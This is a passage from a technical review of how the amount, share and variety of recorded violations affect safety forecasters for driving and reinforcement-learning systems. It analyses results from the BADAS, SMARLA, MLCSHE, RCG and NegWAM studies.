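| DADA-2000 | 75 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| DoTA | 327 | 40 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.72 |

The largest gain, from 0.66 to 0.94, is the least reliable because DAD has only 13 dangerous clips. A forecaster that ranked all 13 above every safe clip would score 1, but its score would drop to 0.64 if three safe clips moved above them. A few clips could therefore account for the gain.

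DoTA has the opposite problem, because dangerous clips make up 89% of the test. Random guessing would score about 0.89, so a score of 0.94 or 0.95 is less impressive than it looks. Even BADAS-1.0, with an AUC of 0.72, often ranked a safe clip above a dangerous one. The extra data barely helped on DoTA. The safe clips in DoTA and DADA-2000 are also artificial, since the researchers cut them from the opening seconds of accident videos.

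That leaves the Nexar test as the best measure of the effect, although its clips are not all independent. The 1,344 clips come from 568 videos, because the researchers cut up to three clips from each dangerous video, with the clips ending 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds before the event.

Goldshmidt and colleagues also trained on amounts of data between the two extremes and found that average precision on a validation set rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of videos, so each doubling added about the same amount. Going from 1,500 to 40,000 videos takes 4.7 doublings, so the gain of 0.05 on the test set is about 0.01 per doubling. If the trend continued, another gain of 0.05 would require more than a million videos.

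With more data, the gap to a perfect score fell from 0.14 for BADAS-Open to 0.09, a smaller drop than the statistical theory of rare events might suggest. If the gap came entirely from a shortage of examples and shrank with the square root of the number of events, it would have fallen to 0.03. Some of the remaining errors probably have causes that more data can't remove, such as collisions that give almost no visible warning.

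The comparison kept the share of dangerous videos at one half, so the share cannot explain the improvement. But the numbers of dangerous and safe videos grew by the same factor, and the larger collection probably also covered more kinds of road and incident. The result supports collecting more of both kinds of video, but it does not show how much of the improvement came from the dangerous ones.

### Incidents that were missing from the training data

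For the public dataset, Moura and colleagues accepted a dangerous video only if it involved another car or a truck and the impact was, or would have been, at the front of the camera car. They excluded incidents involving pedestrians, bicycles, motorcycles, animals and stationary objects.

Goldshmidt and colleagues collected extra videos of the missing kinds and measured BADAS-Open's recall on each, with the warning threshold set at a probability of 0.85. Recall was highest for incidents with other vehicles and slightly lower for trucks and buses. It was notably lower for pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and much lower still for animals.

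The result supports the idea that examples of one kind of violation do not fully prepare a forecaster for another. This evidence is limited because some kinds are harder to forecast whatever the training data, such as a deer running into the road with almost no warning. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have needed to train a second forecaster on the same number of incidents, with the missing kinds included, and test it on the same clips.

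### Many more safe clips and a few more dangerous ones

Nexar built its next forecaster, BADAS-2.0, partly to fill such gaps. *Beyond the Beep* (Goldshmidt, Scott and colleagues, April 2026) presented the model, whose training set had grown to 178,500 labelled videos. Most of the added videos did not show collisions or near misses.

| Training videos | BADAS-Open | BADAS-1.0 | BADAS-2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
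| Collisions and near misses | about 750 | 20,000 | 24,100 |
| Normal driving | about 750 | 20,000 | 119,500 |
| Hard braking | – | – | 34,900 |
| Total | 1,500 | 40,000 | 178,500 |
| Share with a collision or near miss | 50% | 50% | 13.5% |

The number of dangerous videos rose by a fifth, while the number of normal ones rose sixfold. If accuracy depended only on the number of dangerous videos, the earlier trend of 0.01 per doubling would imply almost no improvement.

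The researchers found the new videos in two ways. First, they ran BADAS-1.0 over millions of unlabelled drives and picked out the clips it rated as high risk. Professional annotators then confirmed or rejected each one. When BADAS-1.0 had wrongly rated a clip as high risk with high confidence, the researchers added it to the training set as a hard negative, a safe example easily mistaken for a dangerous one.

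This method misses dangers that the forecaster doesn't recognise. If the forecaster gives a clip of an approaching deer a low risk, for example, the annotators will never receive it. The second method can find some of these cases. Atlas, Nexar's searchable index of its recordings, covers billions of miles of road and sorts the recordings by features such as weather, time of day and the objects in view. The researchers searched it for situations that were scarce in the earlier data, including animal crossings, intersections at night, overtaking, rain, snow and fog, and sent the results to the annotators.

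They also built a test of 888 clips in ten groups of rare events. Its most relevant score is early warning recall, the share of events the forecaster warned about beforehand. The event counts below are consistent with the published percentages and reproduce the published overall figures.

| Group | Events | Warned of in advance, BADAS-1.0 | Warned of in advance, BADAS-2.0 | F1, BADAS-1.0 | F1, BADAS-2.0 |
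|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal | 109 | 72 (66%) | 86 (79%) | 0.842 | 0.938 |
| Pedestrian | 79 | 75 (95%) | 74 (94%) | 0.929 | 0.981 |
| Intersection | 54 | 51 (94%) | 52 (96%) | 0.803 | 0.973 |
| Rain | 37 | 35 (95%) | 35 (95%) | 0.868 | 0.961 |
| Infrastructure | 32 | 22 (69%) | 29 (91%) | 0.807 | 1.000 |
| Overtaking | 30 | 29 (97%) | 30 (100%) | 0.853 | 0.938 |
| Cyclist | 30 | 28 (93%) | 28 (93%) | 0.896 | 0.923 |
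| Motorcyclist | 25 | 23 (92%) | 24 (96%) | 0.960 | 0.980 |
| Snow | 25 | 23 (92%) | 25 (100%) | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| Fog | 14 | 14 (100%) | 14 (100%) | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| All | 435 | 372 (86%) | 397 (91%) | 0.875 | 0.964 |

BADAS-2.0 warned of 25 more events than its predecessor, BADAS-1.0, and 21 of those were in the animal and infrastructure groups, the only two where BADAS-1.0 had been weak. In the other eight groups, BADAS-1.0 had already warned of at least 92% of events, so better data could not help much.

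F1, which gives precision and recall equal weight, improved much more widely, rising in every group except fog, where it was already perfect. In several groups the number of early warnings hardly changed, so F1 probably rose there mostly because of fewer false alarms. F1 must also count late warnings as correct, because BADAS-2.0 scored a perfect 1.000 on infrastructure even though it warned of only 29 of the 32 events in time.

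False alarms also fell on the main Nexar test, from 10.9% of safe clips to 4.6%, while average precision rose from 0.925 to 0.940. (The earlier paper reported 0.91 rather than 0.925, probably because the two papers scored the clips differently.) The researchers credit the hard negatives. If they are right, safe recordings can improve a forecaster a great deal, as long as someone chooses the confusing ones.

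On this reading, the extra safe clips reduced false alarms, and the targeted search improved recall for animals and infrastructure. But several other things changed between the two versions:

- BADAS-2.0 has an extra branch that estimates what the scene will look like one second later and passes this estimate to the final layers.
- It averages information across the image, where BADAS-1.0 used a learned weighting.
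- During training, it received two safe clips for every dangerous one, to counteract their much larger number in the new data.
- The training targets were slightly softened, so that the model did not learn to be completely certain.

Goldshmidt and colleagues write that the gains did not come from a new loss function or a larger network. The main part of the network is the same size as before, but the changes above could still have contributed to the gains. Training the old design on the new data would have shown whether they did.

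The researchers report using BADAS-1.0 to help find candidate clips for the rare-event test, which may also have affected the comparison. Any dangerous clips it found would be ones it could already recognise, which would inflate its recall, while any safe clips would be its own false alarms, which would lower its measured precision. The real improvement in early warnings could therefore be larger than it appears, and the improvement in false alarms smaller.

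The results on outside test sets are even harder to interpret. AUC on DoTA rose from 0.72 to 0.991, a much larger gain than the 27-fold increase in data had produced. The scores for BADAS-1.0 match those in the 2025 paper, so the researchers may have copied them instead of rerunning the old forecaster under the new test procedure. On DAD, average precision fell from 0.94 to 0.922. With 13 dangerous clips, ranking one of them last would lower a perfect score to 0.93.

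Another experiment in the same paper used the same labelled videos but varied the network's earlier training. The researchers trained a small version of BADAS-2.0, with 22 million adjustable parameters instead of 300 million. Starting from random values, it reached an average precision of 0.693 on the rare-event test. When it had first learned to predict hidden parts of 2.25 million unlabelled dashcam videos, it reached 0.974, a gain of 0.28 without additional labelled violations. Some of the unlabelled videos may have contained collisions, but nobody had to find or mark them.

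### How well do forecasters do with a few hundred violations?

A much smaller share of the Nexar videos is enough to train a forecaster that is clearly better than chance. Zhou (2026), in *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation*, trained one on 316 videos. If the split preserved the full dataset's balance, about 158 of them showed a collision or near miss.

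Zhou started from VideoMAEv2, another video model already trained on unlabelled footage, and tested the resulting model on 485 videos not used in training. Average precision was 0.75 and AUC was 0.79, averaged over forecasts made 0.5, 1 and 1.5 seconds before the event. At 1.5 seconds, average precision was 0.65. Random guessing would have scored about 0.5.

BADAS-Open's 0.86 from 1,500 videos is better, but its network has more than three times as many parameters and was tested on different clips, so the difference doesn't measure the effect of the extra videos. If Nexar's trend of 0.01 per doubling also held for smaller datasets, cutting the data from 1,500 videos to 316 would lower the score by only about 0.02. Either the trend is steeper for small datasets or the choice of model explains most of the gap. Zhou was studying how to make the network faster and did not vary the amount of data.

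Another result from the public videos shows how much the rest of the set-up matters. In *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (2026), two AI agents ran about 10,000 experiments to find good forecasters. They used 1,200 of the 1,500 videos (80%) for training and reached an average precision of 0.92 on a validation set of 150. This is higher than the test score of BADAS-Open, which was trained on slightly more data. But it probably overstates the forecaster's performance, because the best of thousands of attempts on 150 videos will score well partly by luck.

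Similar numbers of violations can also give very different results in different tasks. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built a safety monitor for reinforcement-learning agents, which are programs that learn by trial and error to earn a high reward. Briand worked on both this study and the taxiing study.

SMARLA doesn't look at the surroundings. It reads the agent's Q-values, which are the agent's own estimates of how much future reward each possible action will bring. The monitor works like this:

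1. It groups together situations in which the agent's Q-values are nearly the same.
2. It keeps a checklist of which groups the agent has visited so far in the current episode, or run.
3. A random forest, which is a collection of decision trees that vote, turns the checklist into a probability that the episode will end in a violation.
4. The monitor warns when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around that probability passes 50%.

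The researchers tested it on three standard problems. In Cart-Pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart and commits a violation if the cart rolls too far from the centre. In Mountain-Car, a weak car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley and must not cross the left edge. In the highway task, a car drives fast among other traffic and must not hit anything.

| | Cart-Pole | Mountain-Car | Highway |
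|---|---|---|---|
| Training episodes | 2,200 | 2,200 | 4,000 |
| Training episodes with a violation | 215 | 279 | 222 |
| Share of training episodes | 9.8% | 12.7% | 5.6% |
| Violations predicted in 1,000 test episodes | 99 of 99 | 132 of 132 | 40 of 59 |
| False alarms | 11 | 2 | 46 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| F3 score | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

The precision and F3 scores follow from the published counts. The highway recall is based on 59 violations, so the true value could be anywhere from about 55% to 78%, but even 78% is far below the other two recalls.

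The highway monitor had slightly more violations to learn from than the Cart-Pole monitor, and nearly twice as many episodes in total, so the number of violations does not explain the difference. The smaller share of episodes with violations may have contributed. The highway task is also harder to forecast, because the outcome depends on other drivers and the agent can observe only the traffic within a certain range.

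The monitor also had less information, because its checklist had 136 entries for the highway, compared with 1,659 for Cart-Pole and 13,171 for Mountain-Car. Zolfagharian and colleagues suspected that this was the problem, so they replaced the checklist with a count of how often the agent had visited each group, keeping the same training episodes. F1 (here averaged over the safe and unsafe classes) had levelled off at about 0.85 with the checklist, but reached 0.92 with the counts by the 20th step of a 30-step episode.

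The better score came later, leaving less time to act, and false alarms under the cautious warning rule rose from 46 to 67. Still, the experiment shows that a low score does not always mean that the developers need more violations, because the forecaster may be discarding information that their recordings already contain.

### Changing the share and the size separately

Only one of these studies, *Mining Specifications for Predictive Safety Monitoring* (Nesterini, Bartocci and colleagues, 2025), varied the share of unsafe runs and the size of the training set in separate experiments. It used two simulated driving tasks. In the first, a car uses a camera to follow another car and must stay 5 to 15 metres from it, while dark roadside objects may confuse its vision. In the second, a car must change lanes before it touches the traffic cones around a broken-down vehicle.

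The researchers recorded 2,000 training runs and 400 test runs for each task. About 15% of the following runs and 5% of the cone runs were unsafe. The monitor had to predict the outcome 100 simulation steps before the run ended.

Their monitors are short logical rules that a person can read. One rule for the following task requires, in effect, that the camera image contain fewer than 38 black pixels after the first 321 steps. Too many black pixels mean the car is getting too close to a dark object. To find such rules, a program starts with a random one, changes part of it, and usually keeps the change if the rule then makes fewer errors. It produces ten rules, each from a different batch of 200 runs. Each rule gives a margin, which measures how far the run is from breaking it, and the monitor warns if the ten margins add up to zero or less.

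To measure a rule's error, the program adds the share of safe runs the rule gets wrong to the share of unsafe runs it gets wrong, so both classes count equally even if one has 19 times as many runs. The program also adds a large penalty if a rule gets more than 70% of either class wrong, which discourages rules that call everything safe.

Three older methods lacked this protection. In the following task, two of them labelled every test run safe, so they were right 83% of the time but caught none of the 69 unsafe runs. The third caught two. The new monitor caught 53 on average, with a precision of 0.95. On the cone task, it had a recall of 0.96 and a precision of 0.81, while none of the older methods caught more than about 4% of the unsafe runs.

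Nesterini and colleagues then changed the training data and scored the new monitors by F1.

| | Following task | Cone task |
|---|---|---|
| Shares of unsafe runs tried | 5%, 10%, 15% | 2.5%, 5%, 10% |
| Effect of changing the share | none clear | none clear |
| Training runs tried | 500 to 2,000 | 500 to 2,000 |
| Effect of more runs | higher F1 | none clear |

If every training set in the first experiment had 2,000 runs, the sets contained 100 to 300 unsafe runs in the following task and 50 to 200 in the cone task. The monitors therefore did about as well with a third as many violations in the following task, and a quarter as many in the cone task, when safe runs replaced the missing ones.

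In the second experiment, the numbers of safe and unsafe runs fell together. The smallest training set for the following task would have had about 75 unsafe runs, close to the 100 that were enough in the first experiment, but only about 425 safe runs, compared with 1,900. This suggests that a shortage of safe runs caused at least part of the drop. That would be surprising under the statistical theory of rare events, in which additional safe examples soon stop helping. However, the rule-finding program learns from batches, and smaller batches may hurt it for other reasons.

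The researchers attribute the difference between the two tasks to variety. They argue that even a small set represents the cone scenarios well because those scenarios differ little from one another. This explanation is plausible, and it would mean that a developer needs more recordings when the circumstances are more varied, but the researchers did not test it by varying the cone scenarios more. The cone test also had only about 24 unsafe runs, so a single missed violation would change recall by about four percentage points, and the test could not have detected small effects.

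The new method did well on the same data where the older ones failed, so how much harm a low share of violations does depends on how the forecaster learns. Developers who cannot change the training penalty can oversample instead. The system in *VLM-AutoDrive* (2026), for instance, learned from about 53,000 short Nexar clips, with each collision repeated 15 times and each near miss twice.

Goldshmidt and colleagues tested milder repetition. Using each dangerous example twice raised average precision from 0.922 to 0.924. Varying the brightness of the images and adding artificial rain, snow and shadows, without repetition, raised it from 0.922 to 0.931. Using each dangerous example twice as well raised it further, to 0.939. Each of these gains is about as large as the gain from doubling the data once, or smaller.

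### What each comparison isolates

The table shows what changed in each comparison.

| Comparison | Dataset size | Dangerous or unsafe examples | Their share | Variety | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADAS-Open and BADAS-1.0 | 27 times larger | 27 times as many | same | probably wider | none reported |
| BADAS-1.0 and BADAS-2.0 | 4.5 times larger | 1.2 times as many | 50% to 13.5% | deliberately wider | model and training |
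| Repeating dangerous examples in BADAS | no new recordings | no new ones | higher in training | same | none |
| SMARLA's three tasks | 2,200 to 4,000 episodes | 215 to 279 | 5.6% to 12.7% | not measured | the task itself |
| Unsafe share in Nesterini and colleagues | probably the same | up to 4 times as many | up to 4 times higher | similar | none |
| Number of runs in Nesterini and colleagues | up to 4 times larger | up to 4 times as many | same | similar | none |

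The repetition experiment comes closest to isolating the effect of the share of violations. It produced a small benefit in a dataset that already had equal numbers of dangerous and safe videos, so it is weak evidence about datasets in which violations are rare.

No comparison isolates the effect of the number of violations. In the first Nexar comparison, the number grew with the size of the dataset. When Nesterini and colleagues changed the share, they changed the number too, but neither had a clear effect on F1. Unless two effects cancelled out, this is fairly good evidence that, in those two tasks, a few hundred violations were no better than 50 or 100. Zhou used a single training set, so that study shows only the results of training on 316 videos.

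Variety is the least tested of the properties. BADAS-Open has lower recall for incidents involving pedestrians, cyclists and animals. This may be because some kinds of incident were missing from its training data, but these events are also harder to forecast. BADAS-2.0 added some of the scarce kinds and improved most where its predecessor was weakest, but it also added more safe clips and modified the network, so the improvement can't be attributed to variety alone. None of the researchers compared a varied set of violations with an equally large uniform one.

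## What makes a set of violations varied, and how can one be collected?

A set of violations can be varied in the conditions it covers, in the causes of failure it contains or in how much its examples differ from each other, and a set that is varied in one of these ways may not be varied in the others. The taxiing runs cover a wide range of light, cloud and starting positions, yet many of the distance violations have the same cause, TinyTaxiNet's phantom line. Engineers can collect a more varied set in several ways. In one driving simulator, a search for the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions usually found two to three times as many distinct borderline cases as a standard search. In another, driving agents that trained against dangers modelled on real crashes completed about 3 percentage points more of their test drives than agents that trained against cruder ones. Neither experiment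 trained a forecaster, so we can only infer that forecasters would benefit.

### Conditions, causes and distances

Coverage of conditions is the easiest kind of variety to measure. Suppose engineers divide the day into three periods and cloud cover into four levels, giving 12 combinations. If violations occur in nine of them, the set covers 75%. The figure depends on which conditions the engineers list. If they leave out runway wetness, a set with no wet runways can still reach 100%.

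Counting causes takes more work, because engineers discover them only after the runs, and a simple count can mislead. Take 1,000 violations, of which 900 come from a phantom line and 20 from each of five other causes. The set has six causes, but a forecaster would see little of five of them. Ecologists have the same difficulty when one species dominates a forest. One of their measures, the inverse Simpson index, gives an effective number of kinds:

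N = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

where each p is one kind's share of the total. Here N is 1 / (0.9² + 5 × 0.02²), or 1.2. If the six causes were equally common, N would be 6.

A cause is also different from a failure pattern, which is what the failure looks like in the recorded data. Sun glare and worn paint are different causes, but if both make the aircraft drift outward at half a metre a second, a forecaster can learn one pattern and predict both failures. The number of patterns matters more than the number of causes for training a forecaster, although engineers need to know the causes to repair the network.

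The third measure is the distance between examples, such as the average difference between two recordings. The result depends on what the calculation includes, as three hypothetical runs show.

| | Run A | Run B | Run C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | clear morning | cloudy afternoon | clear morning |
| Failure | follows phantom line | follows phantom line | drifts outward |
| Safety metric over three seconds (m) | 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 | 2.1, 2.0, 2.0 | −0.4, 0.2, 0.9 |

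Runs A and B have conditions as far apart as they can be, while A and C have identical conditions. Yet the safety metric differs by an average of only 0.07 metres between A and B, compared with 1.8 metres between A and C. An engineer comparing weather reports would consider a collection of runs like A and B varied, but a forecaster would receive nearly the same curve every time.

The taxiing scenarios of Sharifi and colleagues are varied, but because of the phantom line, the distance violations may have a low effective number of causes. The recordings contain at least one other pattern. An aircraft on the phantom line keeps a good heading, so the 437 runs with a late heading violation must have failed in some other way, at least for a few seconds.

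Anyone with the recordings could measure this more exactly by sorting the 1,038 runs with a late distance violation by how they end. Runs that level off at the same offset probably share the phantom line, while runs still moving outward do not. Anyone doing this could then calculate the effective number of patterns from each group's share of the runs.

### Searching for the boundary

When scenarios are spread evenly, many simulations test conditions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe. MLCSHE, a method in Sharifi's 2024 thesis, searches for conditions on the boundary between safe and unsafe. Sharifi tested it on Pylot, an open-source self-driving system, in the CARLA driving simulator. The learned component was a network that detects obstacles in camera images, and the car had to stay at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle in front.

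The method searches over the detector's outputs as well as the scenario. It replaces the real detector's output with an invented one, such as a pedestrian who appears on the left after two seconds and crosses the image. Each invented obstacle takes 11 values: its label, the times at which it appears and disappears, and the corners of the box around it at the start and end. The program moves the box in a straight line in between, because choosing its position freely at every moment made it wander unrealistically. Each case has 29 values, 22 for two invented obstacles and seven for the road, route, pedestrians, time of day and weather.

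That is a large space to search, so MLCSHE splits it between two populations, one of scenarios and one of detector outputs, which evolve side by side:

1. The program creates ten random scenarios and ten random output sequences.
2. It pairs scenarios with output sequences, simulates every new pair and records whether the car came too close to the vehicle in front.
3. It scores each pair by its closeness to the boundary. A scenario or output sequence takes the score of the best pair that contains it.
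4. In each population, it keeps the best member and up to two random others that differ enough from those already kept. In the next round, the program pairs every member of the other population with these.
5. It breeds new scenarios from old scenarios, and new output sequences from old ones, by mixing the values of two parents and changing some at random. It then returns to step 2.

The boundary is defined by the probability of a violation. Pedestrians in CARLA move at random, and a small change to the input can change how the car's networks respond, so a violation can occur among mostly safe cases. The program therefore calculates what share of the simulated pairs within a certain distance of the one it is scoring led to a violation. Sharifi placed the boundary where that share is 10%.

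The score also takes account of how well the program knows the share. It uses the 95% confidence interval and measures from 10% to whichever end of the interval is further away:

score = (distance from 0.1 to the further end of the interval) / 0.9

A lower score is better. If 3 of 30 neighbours led to violations, the interval runs from 3.5% to 25.6%, and the score is 0.156 / 0.9, or 0.17. If 30 of 300 did, the share is the same, but the interval narrows to between 7.1% and 13.9% and the score falls to 0.04.

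At the end, the program counts distinct boundary solutions, which are pairs that score below a chosen limit and are all at least a chosen distance apart. The distance runs from 0 to 1 and averages two parts: the share of category values (such as weather or obstacle type) that differ, and the average difference between the numerical values, each as a fraction of its range. This count measures variety only among cases near the boundary.

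Sharifi compared MLCSHE with random search and with a standard genetic algorithm, which evolves all 29 values as a single population. Each method had about 1,300 simulations, and Sharifi repeated every search ten times. The table gives the average number of distinct boundary solutions.

| Score limit | Minimum distance | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.1 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 |
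| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | 37.2 | 39.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 0 | 3.7 | 7.9 |
| 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 66.7 | 166.8 |
| 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 8.0 | 17.9 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 | 19.0 | 94.1 | 315.4 |
| 0.20 | 0.2 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |
| 0.20 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 12.3 | 25.6 |

MLCSHE found the most in every row except the strictest. The genetic algorithm soon stopped finding new solutions, but MLCSHE was still finding them when the simulations ran out. MLCSHE started slowly because its first round simulates all 100 possible pairs, but at most settings it was ahead after a fifth of the simulations.

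The strictest row reflects the budget. By the formula, a score below 0.03 requires at least about 470 simulated neighbours, more than a third of the total. The genetic algorithm could reach such a score because it concentrated on a small region, which reduces variety. A score below 0.01 would require more than 4,000 neighbours, so unsurprisingly none of the methods found a solution at that limit.

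The most generous limit, 0.20, has a different problem, because it can count a region as "near the boundary" even if no simulation there led to a violation. The share of violations in such a region is zero, which is only 0.1 from the boundary, so with enough neighbours the region scores 0.1 / 0.9, or 0.11. This may explain why random search finds almost nothing at 0.10 but 19 solutions at 0.20. The rows for 0.05 and 0.10 are therefore the best evidence for MLCSHE. At 0.05, its lead is clear only for the largest minimum distance. At a distance of 0.2, the p-value is 0.049, which is above the 0.01 level that Sharifi set.

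The count also depends heavily on how far apart solutions must be to be considered distinct. At a score limit of 0.10, the same MLCSHE searches yield 167 distinct solutions with a minimum distance of 0.1, but 18 with a minimum distance of 0.3. A developer who reports the number of distinct violations in a dataset should also report the minimum distance.

### Would boundary cases make a smaller training set possible?

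Sharifi and colleagues left it to future work to test whether boundary cases would reduce the data that a forecaster needs. The idea is easiest to defend for a yes-or-no forecaster, which has to learn the boundary between safe and unsafe, because examples far from that boundary help little in locating it.

A forecaster of the safety metric is trained without using the 5-metre limit, so boundary cases would help it only by adding examples of movement near that limit. They might still help a lot, because the forecaster's cautious forecasts matter most there. But a training set of only boundary cases would leave out the ordinary drift near the centreline, which the forecaster also has to predict, and would distort the forecast quantiles in the same way as oversampling.

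A boundary set also contains few violations. With the boundary at 10%, about nine in ten of the cases near it are safe. A developer would have to move the boundary to 50% to get equal numbers of safe and unsafe cases.

The search also takes many simulations. MLCSHE used 1,300, about two thirds as many as the 1,996 taxi runs, and they yielded 57 or 58 distinct cases at a score limit of 0.10 and a minimum distance of 0.2. The developer could also train on recordings of the other simulations, but a fair comparison with evenly spread scenarios would have to count every simulation the search used.

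Because MLCSHE invents detector outputs, its boundary doesn't depend on any particular network and stays useful if a supplier replaces the detector. But some of the invented outputs will never come from a real detector. Sharifi considers this harmless for a monitor, because the system will never reach that part of the space. It is less harmless for training, since simulating impossible errors takes up simulation time and may teach the forecaster patterns that won't occur in practice.

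### Collecting data where the forecaster is weak

A developer who already has a forecaster can look for the conditions in which it does badly, then simulate more of them. Sharifi and colleagues took the first step with their regression tree, which splits the taxi runs by one condition at a time. They tried different depths and minimum group sizes and kept the tree that best predicted the F3 scores of runs left out of the fitting.

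The F3 scores of the three worst groups also give a rough idea of their precision:

| Conditions | Average F3 | Precision if the monitor missed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Afternoon, moderate or heavy cloud | 0.952 | 0.66 |
| Afternoon, little or no cloud | 0.973 | 0.78 |
| Morning, nose starting 7.5 to 10 degrees off to one side | 0.984 | 0.86 |

The last column is not in the article. It follows from the F3 formula, which becomes 10P / (9P + 1) when recall is 1. Assuming perfect recall is reasonable here, because the tree used the transformer's most cautious distance forecasts, which missed almost no violating windows. Misses that rare could hardly lower the average of a large group, so the low scores must come almost entirely from false alarms. On cloudy afternoons, about one warning in three was wrong, compared with one in 13 overall. (These precisions are rough, because the average of many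 F3 scores is not the same as the F3 score of all the windows together.)

Sharifi and colleagues left retraining the monitor for later work. If its weakness is false alarms, the most useful data to collect before retraining is probably safe runs that come close to the limit in cloudy afternoon light, rather than more violations. Nexar's developers added confusing safe clips for the same reason, and false alarms fell.

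The tree leaves about a third of the variation in F3 unexplained, and its typical error for a single run is about 0.017, nearly as large as the difference between cloudy and clear afternoons. It can split only on conditions that the researchers recorded, so it would miss a weakness tied, for example, to worn paint on one stretch of runway. It also can't identify conditions that no run included.

Sharifi and colleagues also mention that knowing where the monitor is unreliable helps developers even without new data, because the system or its operator can be more careful in those conditions and step in earlier.

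### Dangers modelled on real crashes

Much of the danger on a road comes from other people, so a simulator has to generate their behaviour. A common method takes a recording of ordinary traffic and changes one vehicle's path so that it endangers the car being trained. Choosing the path most likely to cause a collision tends to produce drivers who ram the car, which is rare on real roads.

For *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of real accidents. They discarded those with poor visibility, too little footage before the crash or collisions that nobody could have avoided, which left about 144. Software extracted the paths of 385 people and vehicles, and the researchers labelled what each of them did as safe, neutral or unsafe. They counted braking that made the impact milder as safe, even though a crash followed.

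They then trained a network to represent similar behaviours as nearby points, first on a large set of everyday driving data and then on the crashes. A second model proposes 32 paths for the other vehicle to create a dangerous scenario. The program keeps the six paths that come closest to the car being trained, then picks the one whose behaviour is most similar to known unsafe behaviour.

The researchers added this selection step to two existing generators. CAT favours paths that lead close to a collision. SEAL is also designed to force the car off its intended course, and its dangerous vehicle can react during the run. A driving agent then learned by trial and error in the MetaDrive simulator. Each generator altered the same 400 recorded traffic scenes for this training. The table shows the agent's results averaged over seven sets of test scenes, two of them unaltered.

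| Dangers added in training | Drives completed | Crashes | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 39.0% | 24.9% |
| GOOSE (an older generator) | 31.2% | 37.9% | 30.9% |
| CAT | 36.8% | 28.5% | 34.7% |
| CAT with crash-based selection | 40.4% | 28.6% | 31.0% |
| SEAL | 39.8% | 31.3% | 28.9% |
| SEAL with crash-based selection | 42.8% | 30.7% | 26.5% |

Crash-based selection raised the completion rate by 3.6 percentage points with CAT and 3.0 with SEAL. The published gain of 9.2% is relative to the older methods' scores. The agents crashed about as often as before, but they did better because they left the road less often. They had probably learned from more realistic dangers to swerve less violently.

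The kind of danger therefore mattered even with the number of base scenes held constant. Adding GOOSE's dangers left the agent worse off than adding none. More extreme scenarios weren't better either. Across the tested agents, 33% of drives succeeded in SEAL's altered scenes and 39% in the crash-based ones, so the milder set was the better training material. It contained more near misses and glancing collisions, and fewer direct hits from the side.

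Much of the gain seems to come from the crash videos themselves. With SEAL, an agent completed 38.4% of its drives when the selection network had learned only from everyday driving, and 42.8% when the network had also learned from the 144 crashes. But each figure is an average of only four training runs, which often differed by several percentage points. On the unaltered hard scenes, the agent scored 36.5% with or without crash-based selection.

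This experiment comes close to a controlled test of variety, but it changes which dangers the agent meets without measuring how many kinds there are. The crash-based scenes may have been more varied, more realistic or better matched to the agent's ability. Comparing equally dangerous sets drawn from few and from many kinds of crash would isolate variety, but the researchers did not do this. The agent also learns to drive rather than to forecast violations.

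### Failures that are not on the list

When a method picks dangers from a list of candidates, the set it collects can only be as varied as the list. *Reinforcing End-to-End Autonomous Driving Safety via Negative-Aware Planning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this limit in its own method, NegWAM, which trains a model that plans a car's path from camera images. Such models learn mostly by imitating human drivers, so their training examples show the right path but not the nearby wrong ones.

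Zhang and colleagues first considered letting the model generate its own failures. But when they sampled eight paths for the same scene, the paths differed by an average of only 2 centimetres, far too little for a varied set. They instead used a fixed list of about 16,000 four-second paths. For each training scene, a program keeps the paths that stay within a metre of the human driver's on average, leaving out any that are almost identical to it. It then checks these against the recorded traffic and saves those that get a safety score of zero, for example because the car would hit something or leave the road.

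Training pushes the model away from these failures and teaches it to rate the human path above them. On a set of difficult scenes, the original model scored 37.7 out of 100. The same amount of extra training raised the score to 38.2 without the failures and to 40.4 with them. So training on recorded failures close to good driving can improve a model more than extra practice on good driving alone.

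The researchers acknowledge that the model gets no direct training signal from unusual manoeuvres and interactions outside the list. It might still generalise to some of them, but training won't correct it where it doesn't. About 14% of the training samples had no usable failure. A developer who collects violations faces a similar problem when the simulator can't produce a certain failure, for example because it has no animals or worn road markings, and generating more violations in that simulator won't fill the gap.

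Two other limits concern how one measures variety. A path gets the same zero whether it runs a red light or hits a pedestrian, so a count of failures doesn't show how many kinds there are. The distance between two paths is also a poor measure of how much they differ in danger. A route through a junction can be safe, but fatal if the car arrives a second earlier, as an approaching lorry passes. Zhang and colleagues note that timing, relative speed and road layout all affect the outcome in ways that distance doesn't capture.

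### From simulated to real violations

A simulated violation is useful for training only if the seconds before it resemble the seconds before a real one. For example, TinyTaxiNet's phantom line may come from the way X-Plane draws the runway, in which case a forecaster trained on those runs learns to predict a failure that won't happen at a real airport. The recordings are valuable if the network also makes this mistake with real cameras, but we can't tell from the simulated runs alone whether it does.

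Moving between simulators already causes difficulties. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on recorded driving, then tested it without further training in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator in which the car's choices affect what happens next. They compared it with DriveWAM, an earlier model of the same type, on a score that combines progress along the route with safety and comfort.

| HUGSIM scenarios | DriveWAM | NegWAM |
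|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 |
| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 |

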